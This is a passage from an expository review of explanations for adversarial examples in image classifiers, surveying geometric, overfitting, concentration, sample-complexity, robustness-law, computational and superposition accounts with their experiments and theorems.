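Tanay and Griffin's own explanation concerns the angle of the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier switches from one label to another. Real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of possible inputs. Accuracy depends mainly on where the boundary crosses this sheet and little on the angle at which it crosses, but a boundary tilted until it almost lies along the sheet is close to every image.

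In one example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data but cuts the distance from a typical point to the boundary by a factor of about six.

They attribute the lean to overfitting. In the black-and-white problem, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so no classifier could get below 2.5% error on new data. With suitable regularisation (any constraint that discourages a model from fitting its training set too closely), the classifier's weights stayed within about 3 degrees of the direction between the two class averages. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every training image, including the noise, and its weights turned by about 87 degrees. The perturbations that fooled this classifier were barely visible and looked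 like static.

Leaning can improve accuracy, however. In the example from Ilyas and colleagues with two equally informative inputs, the most accurate classifier gives ten times more weight to the low-variance input. Tanay and Griffin therefore distinguish a lean that improves accuracy from one that only fits noise. They guessed that deep networks have the second kind, mainly because the perturbations look like static. This is weak evidence, since perturbations that reverse useful features can also look like static.

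The remedy also has limited scope. Regularisation limited the lean only when Tanay and Griffin applied it to raw pixel values. They then rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance, a common preparatory step, and trained a regularised classifier on them. Its error was only 1.5%, but a perturbation of around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. A deep network computes its answer from features far removed from pixels, and Tanay and Griffin concede that they do not know how to regularise one effectively, or whether it is possible. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training does this by removing the lean along low-variance directions.

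### Boundaries with dimples

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extend the geometric picture to deep networks. They start from the common view that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. They argue that corrections early in training push the decision boundary towards this surface until it lies very close to it. Later corrections, in their account, make shallow dimples in the boundary, so that it passes, for example, just below images of dogs and just above images of frogs.

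An attacker can then cross the boundary with a short step off the surface, rather than travelling along it from dogs to frogs. Because that step leads away from all natural images, the perturbation resembles neither animal. On this account, adversarial training mostly deepens the dimples.

Shamir and colleagues tested this by approximating the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. For CIFAR-10, the autoencoder compressed each image from 3,072 dimensions to 128. An attack confined to the surface had to move an image about 6.2 times as far as an unrestricted attack did, while an attack confined to directions off the surface had to move it only 1% farther. On larger ImageNet photographs, the attack confined to the surface had to move the image 5.7 times as far.

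These ratios are weak evidence that training makes the boundary stay close to the surface, because a gradient pointing in a random direction would produce similar ones. Almost all directions in a 3,072-dimensional space point away from a 128-dimensional surface. With a random gradient, an attack confined to the surface would therefore have to go about √(3,072/128) ≈ 4.9 times as far as an unconfined one on CIFAR-10, and about 6.5 times as far on ImageNet.

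The dimples suggest a different reading of the deterministic set, on which networks learned to classify real images from seemingly mislabelled ones. Suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance ε below the dogs. The attack moves each dog down by 2ε, and the new label is "frog". If the second network also leaves a gap of ε, its boundary will run ε above the altered dogs, in the same place as the first network's. Unaltered dogs are above that boundary, so the second network labels them "dog". Shamir and colleagues present this as compatible with non-robust features, which they associate with directions off the surface. They leave transfer as an open problem. Both boundaries being close to the surface does not explain why the same step, out of thousands of possible directions, should cross both.

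### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

Nakkiran found a way to isolate defects that belong to a single network, which none of these accounts does. He suspected that ordinary PGD also picks up real features. For example, aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, so an attack meant to make a network label a dog as "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer, and other networks will respond to the blue as well.

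To prevent this, he trained a target network f on CIFAR-10, along with an ensemble of ten networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights. For an image x with true label y and a chosen wrong label t, the attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over the ensemble of L(fᵢ, x, y).

The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the ensemble on the right one. At each step, the attacker moves the image against the sum of the two terms' gradients, then brings it back within the budget as in PGD. Making the dog bluer would lower the first term but raise the second, because the ensemble also associates blue with planes. The attack therefore favours changes that affect f but not the other networks.

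Nakkiran then tested the examples on a new network outside the ensemble. He also repeated the deterministic-set experiment, in which every altered image gets the label of the next class. The last two columns below give the resulting network's accuracy on ordinary test images, measured against their true labels and against labels shifted to the next class.

| Attack and budget | Fools target | Fools fresh network | True labels | Shifted labels |
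|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack fooled its target network almost as well as PGD did, but it rarely fooled other networks. Networks trained on his examples scored below the 10% expected by chance on the true labels. For any network other than the target, an altered image of a dog still has all the features of a dog, but its label is "frog". The new network therefore learns to label dogs as frogs, and the perturbation contains nothing that would help it recognise a real frog.

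Nakkiran concludes that standard PGD finds features but that bugs are abundant too. His experiment shows that an attacker who looks for bugs can find them for almost any image, but it can't show how often ordinary attacks rely on them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* addresses that question with a measurement, which suggests that bugs are common when the allowed perturbation is small.

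### Adversarial squares

Nakkiran's other construction is a dataset on which vulnerability appears even though the classes are far apart. Each image is an all-white (+1) or all-black (−1) square the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. A tenth of the labels are wrong. A classifier that sums the pixels and checks the sign identifies the colour perfectly and withstands any L∞ perturbation up to 0.9.

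Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 images of squares until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changing each pixel by 0.01, a tenth of the noise already present, then changed the network's answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

The difference comes from the roughly 1,000 wrong labels. Early in training, the network learns the rule that separates white from black. To fit a white square labelled "black", it must then use that square's noise to distinguish it from the white squares around it, and change its answer over a very short distance. The construction needs both pixel noise and wrong labels. Without pixel noise, all white squares would be identical, so no network could fit the wrong labels. Fitting the data would not require such sharp changes if every label were correct.

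Ilyas and colleagues might say that the network had found a useful non-robust feature of the squares, and many features meet their definition if it is taken literally. One is a function that returns a square's average brightness whenever every pixel is within 0.1 of pure black or white, and minus the average brightness otherwise. It predicts the label as well as brightness does, but nudging one pixel slightly past the limit reverses it. Nakkiran points out that one can build a fragile version like this of any robust feature on any dataset. He therefore regards the definition as vacuous, since meeting it doesn't show whether the data themselves have a vulnerable direction.

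### The reply to Nakkiran

Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the original team, accept both constructions and agree with Nakkiran that some adversarial examples are bugs and others reverse useful features. Their thesis still holds, because fixing every bug would leave the useful non-robust features in place.

They also argue that his result supports their view. If transfer depends on shared features, a new network trained on examples that do not transfer should learn nothing about real images, and that is what he found.

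The result also counts against another explanation of the original experiment, that a new network learns from the mislabelled images only because they trace the old network's decision boundary. Nakkiran's images record the old network's answers just as accurately, but a network trained on them does not reproduce the old network's boundary. The dimpled-boundary account has a similar problem, because Nakkiran's attack also moves each image across the old network's boundary. The account needs a further reason why the new network's boundary ends up elsewhere.

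One part of the reply is less secure. Engstrom and colleagues argue that if PGD introduced only a slight trace of non-robust features, a new network would still rely mainly on the robust features that point to the shifted label. That did not happen in their own experiment, but in Nakkiran's L∞ run with ordinary PGD, the network predicted the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the correct label 23.7%. Networks learned real features from PGD perturbations in both experiments, but whether they rely on these more than on the robust features depends on the set-up.

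### What a better fit should change

If adversarial examples are mostly defects of the fit, the weakness should shrink as data, regularisation and optimisation improve, even without training against an attacker. More images and cleaner labels would leave less noise to fit, and the smallest successful perturbation should grow. On the feature account, more data need not help, because it only strengthens the evidence that a fragile pattern is useful for prediction. The linear and dimpled-boundary accounts also give less reason to expect improvement from data alone. They trace the weakness to what makes networks easy to train, so it should last until engineers can train less linear models or more sharply curved boundaries.

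Label noise offers the most direct test. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows theoretically that fitting noise can leave ordinary accuracy intact and still make a model highly vulnerable, even when the true rule is robust. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove that with enough data, any classifier that fits a noisy training set perfectly must be vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs. This is because a large share of all inputs will then lie close to mislabelled training points, whose wrong labels the classifier reproduces. The amount of data the proof requires can be impossibly large. For handwritten digits and a perturbation budget of 0.2, they estimate some 10⁷⁸⁴ images, whereas experiments show a strong effect with 50,000. They also prove that some classifiers could fit the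 noise and stay robust, so the damage seen in practice must depend on how networks fit it.

In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, real labelling mistakes also do less harm than the same number of random ones, so the squares are an unusually severe case. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found mislabelled images in both the standard digit collection and CIFAR, and found that adversarially trained networks do not fit some of them. But removing the noisy labels was not enough to make networks robust. They attribute part of the remaining weakness to a bias of standard training towards simple boundaries. That bias would also be a defect of the fit, but cleaner data would not repair it.

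## The view that the weakness follows from general limits

Adversarial examples may have causes that better training can't remove. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists three: a robust classifier may not exist, learning one may take too much data, or finding one may take too much computation. If none of these applies, according to the paper, researchers just haven't found the right algorithm yet. Later work added that a robust model may have to be far larger than one that is only accurate. Theorems support each of these limits for specific problems, but researchers dispute whether recognising photographs is such a problem.

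### Why a rare error can be close to everything

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions have radii 1 and 1.3, and a classifier has to tell which one a point lies on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet when Gilmer and colleagues ran PGD along the surface of the inner sphere, they found errors an average of 0.18 away from randomly chosen points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

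Pick any direction as north. The height of a random point above the equator has a standard deviation of 1/√500 ≈ 0.045, so nearly the whole surface lies close to the equator. Now suppose that a classifier's errors fill a cap around the north pole. If the cap holds 1% of the surface, its edge is only 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of about 0.10. A typical point is therefore about a tenth of the radius away from an error. Isoperimetric inequalities, which limit how far a region of a given size can stay from everything else, show that no other shape does better than a cap. Whatever the classifier, then,

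average distance to the nearest error ≤ roughly z/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate.

This limit rises very slowly as classifiers improve. An error rate of one in ten million gives z = 5.2 and a distance of 0.23. Doubling the distance allowed at 1% error requires an error rate of about one in 600,000. The three architectures that Gilmer and colleagues tested all came close to the limit.

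But the theorem only applies to classifiers that make errors, and high dimension brings those errors near correctly classified points without causing them. A rule that classifies points by whether their distance from the centre exceeds 1.15 makes no errors, and no step shorter than 0.15 can fool it. With unlimited training data, Gilmer and colleagues obtained a perfect classifier from a network whose units square their inputs. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that comes close to that result with a modest amount of data.

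Two other theorems cover even perfect classifiers. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat an image as a point in a cube, with one dimension per pixel value. Let U be the peak density of a class, relative to an even spread over the cube. If the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube, then a random member of the class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

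1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For an evenly spread class, U = 1, and 99.97% of its members are either misclassified or within a distance of 1 of a point that the classifier labels differently. By comparison, the cube that contains CIFAR-10 images measures 55 between opposite corners.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes instead that a smooth generator produces the images. The generator turns d normally distributed random numbers into a picture, and moving those numbers by one unit changes the picture by at most L. For any classifier that assigns no more than half of the images to any one class, at least 83% of images lie within 2L of an image it labels differently. A typical image has a length of about √d on the same scale, so 2L is small by comparison when d is large and the generator is smooth. If two classifiers disagree on only a small share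 of images, the theorem also predicts transfer, meaning that most images have a perturbation of this size that fools both.

### Whether photographs meet the assumptions

Theorems that apply to every classifier also apply to people. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, object that such bounds fail to capture the phenomenon, since people easily recognise the images that fool networks. Fawzi and colleagues agree that the theorems apply to people, and conclude that if human vision withstands small perturbations, natural images can't come from a very smooth generator with a great many random inputs. The theorems also don't guarantee that the true label stays the same, which the definition of an adversarial example requires.

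Photographs are not spread evenly over the cube. Neighbouring pixels vary together, so a class occupies a tiny part of the cube at very high density. Even if the only restriction on a CIFAR-10 class were that each of an image's 3,072 values stayed within one half of its range, U would be 2³⁰⁷². The formula would then guarantee nothing below an L2 distance of about 18, equivalent to changing every value by a third of its range. An L∞ budget of 8/255 permits an L2 distance of at most 1.7.

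Shafahi and colleagues show that dimension alone does not explain the vulnerability. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This does not tighten the theoretical limit for all classifiers, because doubling the width of an image doubles both the perturbation needed and the image's L2 length. Adversarially trained networks followed this prediction, but networks with standard training became easier to fool. CIFAR-10 photographs have almost the same number of dimensions as digits of 56 by 56 pixels, but they were far more vulnerable under either kind of training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the norm.

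Where researchers have compared such limits with trained networks, the networks were much more fragile than the limits require. For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculate that a quarter of images must lie close to an image with another label, at a distance of no more than 10% of their own vector length. The actual distance was 0.02% for a network with standard training and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, so even the better network could in principle have been 50 times more robust. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For a network with a similar error rate, the average distance to an error was 1.3.

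Recent work has not closed this gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the concentration result "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible". *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites a proof that robust classifiers can exist when each class is sufficiently localised. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves a result about particular networks rather than all classifiers. It shows that convolutional networks, the usual design for images, have adversarial examples even when their weights are random. Such networks have learned nothing, so neither useful patterns nor overfitting can explain their adversarial examples.

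Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, stress that even when data are localised, an attacker has many directions off the surface on which images lie. This need not be a lasting limit, because Fawzi and colleagues prove that if a classifier first replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce, an attacker who leaves the surface must move the input at least half as far as one who stays on it.

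### From random noise to adversarial examples

Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses an exactly known distribution instead, made up of copies of a single image with random noise added.

Suppose that the noise in each pixel value has a standard deviation of σ = 0.1, that the decision boundary near the image is flat, and that 1% of the noisy copies land on the wrong side. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. Along any one direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, however many dimensions there are, and it exceeds 2.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23 one time in a hundred. The boundary must therefore be 0.23 away. In general,

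distance to the boundary = σz,

with z defined as before. The length of the whole noise vector, however, is typically σ√n, which is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. A classifier that makes 1% errors on random perturbations of length 5.54 thus has an error 24 times closer.

For each test image, Ford and colleagues compared the noise level that caused a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Although the boundaries of real networks are not flat, most results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

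The agreement can be poor for individual images. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a panda photograph, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. That rate predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found a different wrong label at only 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of all the noisy copies are within σz of an error. The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image they were made from. For example, a classifier that errs only on inputs more than 5.71 from the clean image would get about 1% of the copies wrong under the noise described above. A typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 from an error, but the clean image would be safe from any perturbation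 of size up to 5.71. The adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues is a milder example, since it withstands small perturbations better than a standard network but doesn't do better on noise.

For most networks, then, adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as we should expect from the networks' errors on noisy images. Those errors still need to be explained, and they are hard to remove. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15 until it classified 99.9% of them correctly, but its accuracy on new images with the same noise was only 77.5%.

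### Robust learning may need more data

Schmidt and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to a shortage of training examples. In their main model, the label y is +1 or −1, and an input is y times a fixed pattern of d numbers, plus independent normal noise in each number. The learner has to estimate the pattern from labelled examples.

Suppose d = 10,000, the pattern is made of +1s and −1s, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6. The simplest learner uses a single example, multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out over 10,000 numbers, so the classifier is 99.7% accurate on new inputs.

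An attacker who may shift each number by up to 0.25 cuts this accuracy to about 28%. The average score for a correct answer is 10,000. The attacker can lower it by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise doesn't cancel in that sum. The weights average about 4.9 in absolute size, compared with 1 for the true pattern, so the attack lowers the score by about 12,100. A learner that averages two examples is right on about 69% of attacked inputs, and one that averages five is right on about 99%.

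Five examples is a small requirement, but it grows with the dimension d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that when the noise grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, one example is always enough for ordinary accuracy, while robust accuracy requires on the order of ε²√d examples. No learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor of about log d. With too few examples, the best available estimate of the pattern is so faint that the attacker can subtract it from one class and add it to the other, making the classes indistinguishable to anyone who has seen only those examples. The same perturbation works against every algorithm trained on them, which is another possible reason that adversarial examples transfer between models.

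In this model, enough data makes even a simple averaging learner robust, whereas no amount does in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues.

Real datasets show signs of such a shortage. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified almost all of its attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images. On a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did.

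The size of the gap depends heavily on the data. Schmidt and colleagues analyse a second model, in which every input number is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each number to the nearer of the two undoes any shift smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough, even under attack. A similar rounding step greatly reduced the data needed for handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

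The robustness of human vision doesn't count against this argument, since people see far more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images while growing up. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn raise a different objection. If a list of N candidate classifiers contains a robust one, a learner could test every candidate against the worst perturbations of the training examples and keep the best. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of N, so squaring N only doubles it. They conclude that data is probably not the main obstacle, although checking such a list could take an exponentially long time.

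### Smooth fits need large models

To resist small perturbations, a model's output must not change too steeply. The Lipschitz constant of a function is its steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise warrants, its Lipschitz constant must be at least on the order of

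√(nd/p).

About n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but the fitted function's slope may then be as large as √d. Keeping the slope near 1 takes about nd parameters.

The proof compares the number of functions a model can express with the chance that any one of them fits random labels of +1 and −1. In data that satisfy isoperimetry, a function with a small slope stays close to its average at almost every point, so it is unlikely to be near +1 on half of the examples and near −1 on the rest. The chance that a given function with slope at most L fits all the labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can express roughly exp(p) different functions. For one of them to be likely to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

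Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to published results, in a comparison they call highly speculative. For handwritten digits, the law suggests that a robust model needs between 10⁶ and 10⁷ parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached 95% at 3 × 10⁶. For ImageNet, which has 14 million images, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust model needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The robustly trained networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹.

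The ImageNet figure depends on a number that nobody knows. Pixels vary together, so the relevant d is smaller than the pixel count, and the estimate implies a value between about 700 and 7,000. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a study that puts the effective dimension of ImageNet at about 40. With that value, the law would ask for about 6 × 10⁸ parameters, which existing networks already had. (They caution that data confined to a small region can behave as if they had more dimensions.)

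Several papers have since relaxed the assumptions:

- **Isoperimetry.** Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, shows that a weaker form of concentration gives the same rate. Without any such assumption, little remains. *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises the bound from *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) for general bounded data as growing like n^(1/d), which for the size of CIFAR-10 is 1.004.
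- **Bounded weights.** *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes this condition for two-layer networks, up to a logarithmic factor. Three-layer networks with unlimited weights can break the law.
- **Numerical outputs.** The original law concerns models that predict a number. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a similar requirement, on the order of nd parameters, for classifiers.

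Even with these extensions, the law doesn't guarantee that a large model is robust, because it sets only a minimum slope and a large model can be much steeper. The law also still requires label noise, since without noise a small, smooth and perfectly accurate model might exist. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law doesn't apply if training stops before the model fits the noise, which agrees with the evidence that fitting wrong labels damages robustness.

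A Lipschitz constant measures how steep a function is at its steepest point, so even a large one does not imply that most images are vulnerable. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data and still be almost flat on average. The law therefore implies less about typical images than the concentration theorems do.

### A robust classifier may be too hard to find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn favour the view that the obstacle to robustness is computational. They construct a task that a simple linear classifier solves accurately but not robustly. A robust classifier exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify it, but no algorithm of a very common type can find it in a reasonable time.

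The construction hides the robust solution in a few randomly chosen directions of high-dimensional, normally distributed noise. The two classes are far apart along these directions, but their averages, variances and many higher moments match those of plain noise. Someone who knows the directions can classify robustly. A "statistical query" algorithm, which learns only from averages over the data, can detect almost no difference between the classes along these directions and needs exponentially many queries to do so. Most standard methods are of this type, including gradient descent, which is used to train neural networks. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), replaces the restriction to statistical queries with a standard assumption from cryptography. It also makes the hidden classifier robust to perturbations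 about as large as the inputs themselves.

If vision were like this, standard training would settle on fragile features even though the data contained robust ones, and better optimisation would not help. But the proof concerns tasks designed to make their solutions hard to find, and nobody has shown that robust features of photographs are hard to find in the same way. The limited success of adversarial training suggests that at least some of them are easy to find, though others may not be. On the constructed tasks, efficient algorithms of this type do no better than guessing under attack, but on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used gradient descent to adversarially train a network that did much better.

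## The view that crowded representations cause the weakness

ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vector of only 512 internal activations. Some researchers who study how networks compute their answers suspect that this kind of crowding makes networks vulnerable. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, some of the features have to overlap, so an attacker can change the network's estimate of one feature by altering others. A network can have this weakness without having overfitted, and may even be making the best possible use of limited space.

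### How features share dimensions

A network's representation of an input is the vector h of activations at some layer. In the simplest picture, each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and an activation aᵢ that measures how strongly the feature is present, so that h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … . A later layer reads feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ),

where the sum runs over every feature i other than j. The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from the others. Each of them contributes its activation times its overlap with feature j. The overlap vⱼ·vᵢ is 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

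Superposition means encoding more features than there are dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes little interference when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one input, because an absent feature has an activation of zero.

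Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks use superposition when features are sparse enough. Their networks compressed a list of features into fewer dimensions, then reconstructed the list, finishing with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features if they were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

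### A four-feature example

Opposite pairs are simple enough to attack by hand. Suppose that each of four inputs measures the evidence for one class, and that the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A network stores the four inputs in two dimensions along the directions

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (−1, 0), v₄ = (0, −1).

It then reads each class along its own direction and answers with the highest reading.

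The input (1, 0.7, 0, 0) has the representation (1, 0.7). The reading is 1 for class 1 and 0.7 for class 2, so the network correctly answers class 1. An attacker then raises only the third input, from 0 to 0.35. Because v₃ is opposite to v₁, the reading for class 1 falls to 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The reading for class 2 is still 0.7, so the network switches to class 2, even though the input still has more evidence for class 1 (1) than for class 2 (0.7) or class 3 (0.35).

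The attacker can use a smaller perturbation by spreading the change across three inputs. Lowering the first input by 0.11 and raising the second and third by 0.11 gives (0.89, 0.81, 0.11, 0). The readout is then 0.78 for class 1 and 0.81 for class 2, although the right answer is still class 1. The L2 size of this perturbation is 0.19 instead of 0.35.

With four dimensions, the network could keep all four directions at right angles, and the third input would have no effect on the reading for class 1. The attacker could then make class 2 win only by giving it more evidence than class 1, which would change the right answer. The two-dimensional network may still do well on natural data if evidence for classes 1 and 3 rarely occurs together.

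### Vulnerability in toy models

Elhage and colleagues had already noticed this vulnerability. In their toy network without superposition, the output for the first feature depends only on the first input, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small number. Each of these small weights has little effect alone, but an attacker can exploit all of them together.

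Elhage and colleagues measured the effect by allowing perturbations with an L2 norm of up to a tenth of the average input's. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They note that more data might not help, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data. But they were hesitant to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

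In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the bolder claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained 30 toy networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied the sparsity of the data to control how much superposition formed. Under the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, features per dimension correlated with vulnerability at about 0.99.

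A gradient-based attack gave a less tidy picture. Vulnerability still rose overall, but it dropped sharply around the point where the features settled into opposite pairs. The number of features per dimension is therefore not enough to predict vulnerability, and the way they overlap matters too. (Opposite pairs don't make a network safe, as the four-feature example shows.)

### Predicting the attack

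Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) work out which attack should be most effective given the overlaps in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their networks solve a larger version of the four-feature task, in which several sparse inputs can count as evidence for each class. A matrix W maps the input x to a representation h = Wx with fewer dimensions than there are classes, and the score for class c is w_c·h.

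To move the answer from a source class s to a target class t, an attacker wants to raise the target's score relative to the source's. A perturbation δ changes the difference between the two scores by

(w_t − w_s)·Wδ = δ·Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

For a perturbation of fixed L2 size, this dot product is largest when δ points the same way as the vector it multiplies, so the best attack is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s),

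where ∝ means "proportional to". Each input therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between its own direction and w_t − w_s. In the four-feature example, the formula gives (−1, 1, 1, −1) for an attack from class 1 to class 2. Half of the change goes to inputs that have nothing to do with either class. (The hand-made attack left out the fourth input because it was already zero.)

PGD finds perturbations that closely match the formula. The cosine similarity between the two (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle) was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored about 0. But the formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this form, crowded or not, so the match doesn't explain why such attacks succeed. In their September 2026 review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues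 also caution that the formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

Better evidence comes from removing the crowding. When Stevinson and colleagues gave a network as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without changing the right answer. They also varied the number of classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed. Robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.2 was as follows:

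| Network width | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robustness falls steeply along each row, although the network's width stays the same. Adding classes also makes the task harder, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. A third experiment kept one class direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not affect that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

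### Why attacks would transfer

The formula depends only on how the directions overlap. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps are the same in both networks, and so is the best attack. Transfer should therefore depend on whether separately trained networks learn the same arrangement of directions.

Stevinson and colleagues expected correlations in the data to settle this, because a network has most to gain from reducing interference between features that often occur together. They trained networks from different random starting weights under three conditions and tested 45 pairs of networks in each:

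- When the inputs were independent, the networks arrived at different arrangements, and attacks transferred 5% of the time.
- When inputs occurred together in pairs, the arrangements were partly alike, and transfer rose to 33%.
- When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the arrangements were nearly identical, and transfer reached 98%.

This could explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer between networks, and also why the transfer is limited, since networks trained on similar images may share only part of their geometry. But the arrangement isn't always stable in real classifiers. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on millions of other images, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but the order of the class directions varied at random from run to run.

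### Image classifiers

Nobody has a list of the features in a real image classifier, but the final layer has one known direction per class, given by the weights that compute that class's score. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches, on CIFAR-10. They inserted a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the ten class scores.

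For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score up or down. They compared this with the overlap between each class's direction and w_t − w_s, leaving out the source and target classes because any successful attack moves those in the expected way. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for instance, also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship". The attacks in this table had an L∞ budget of 2/255:

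| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation with overlaps | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

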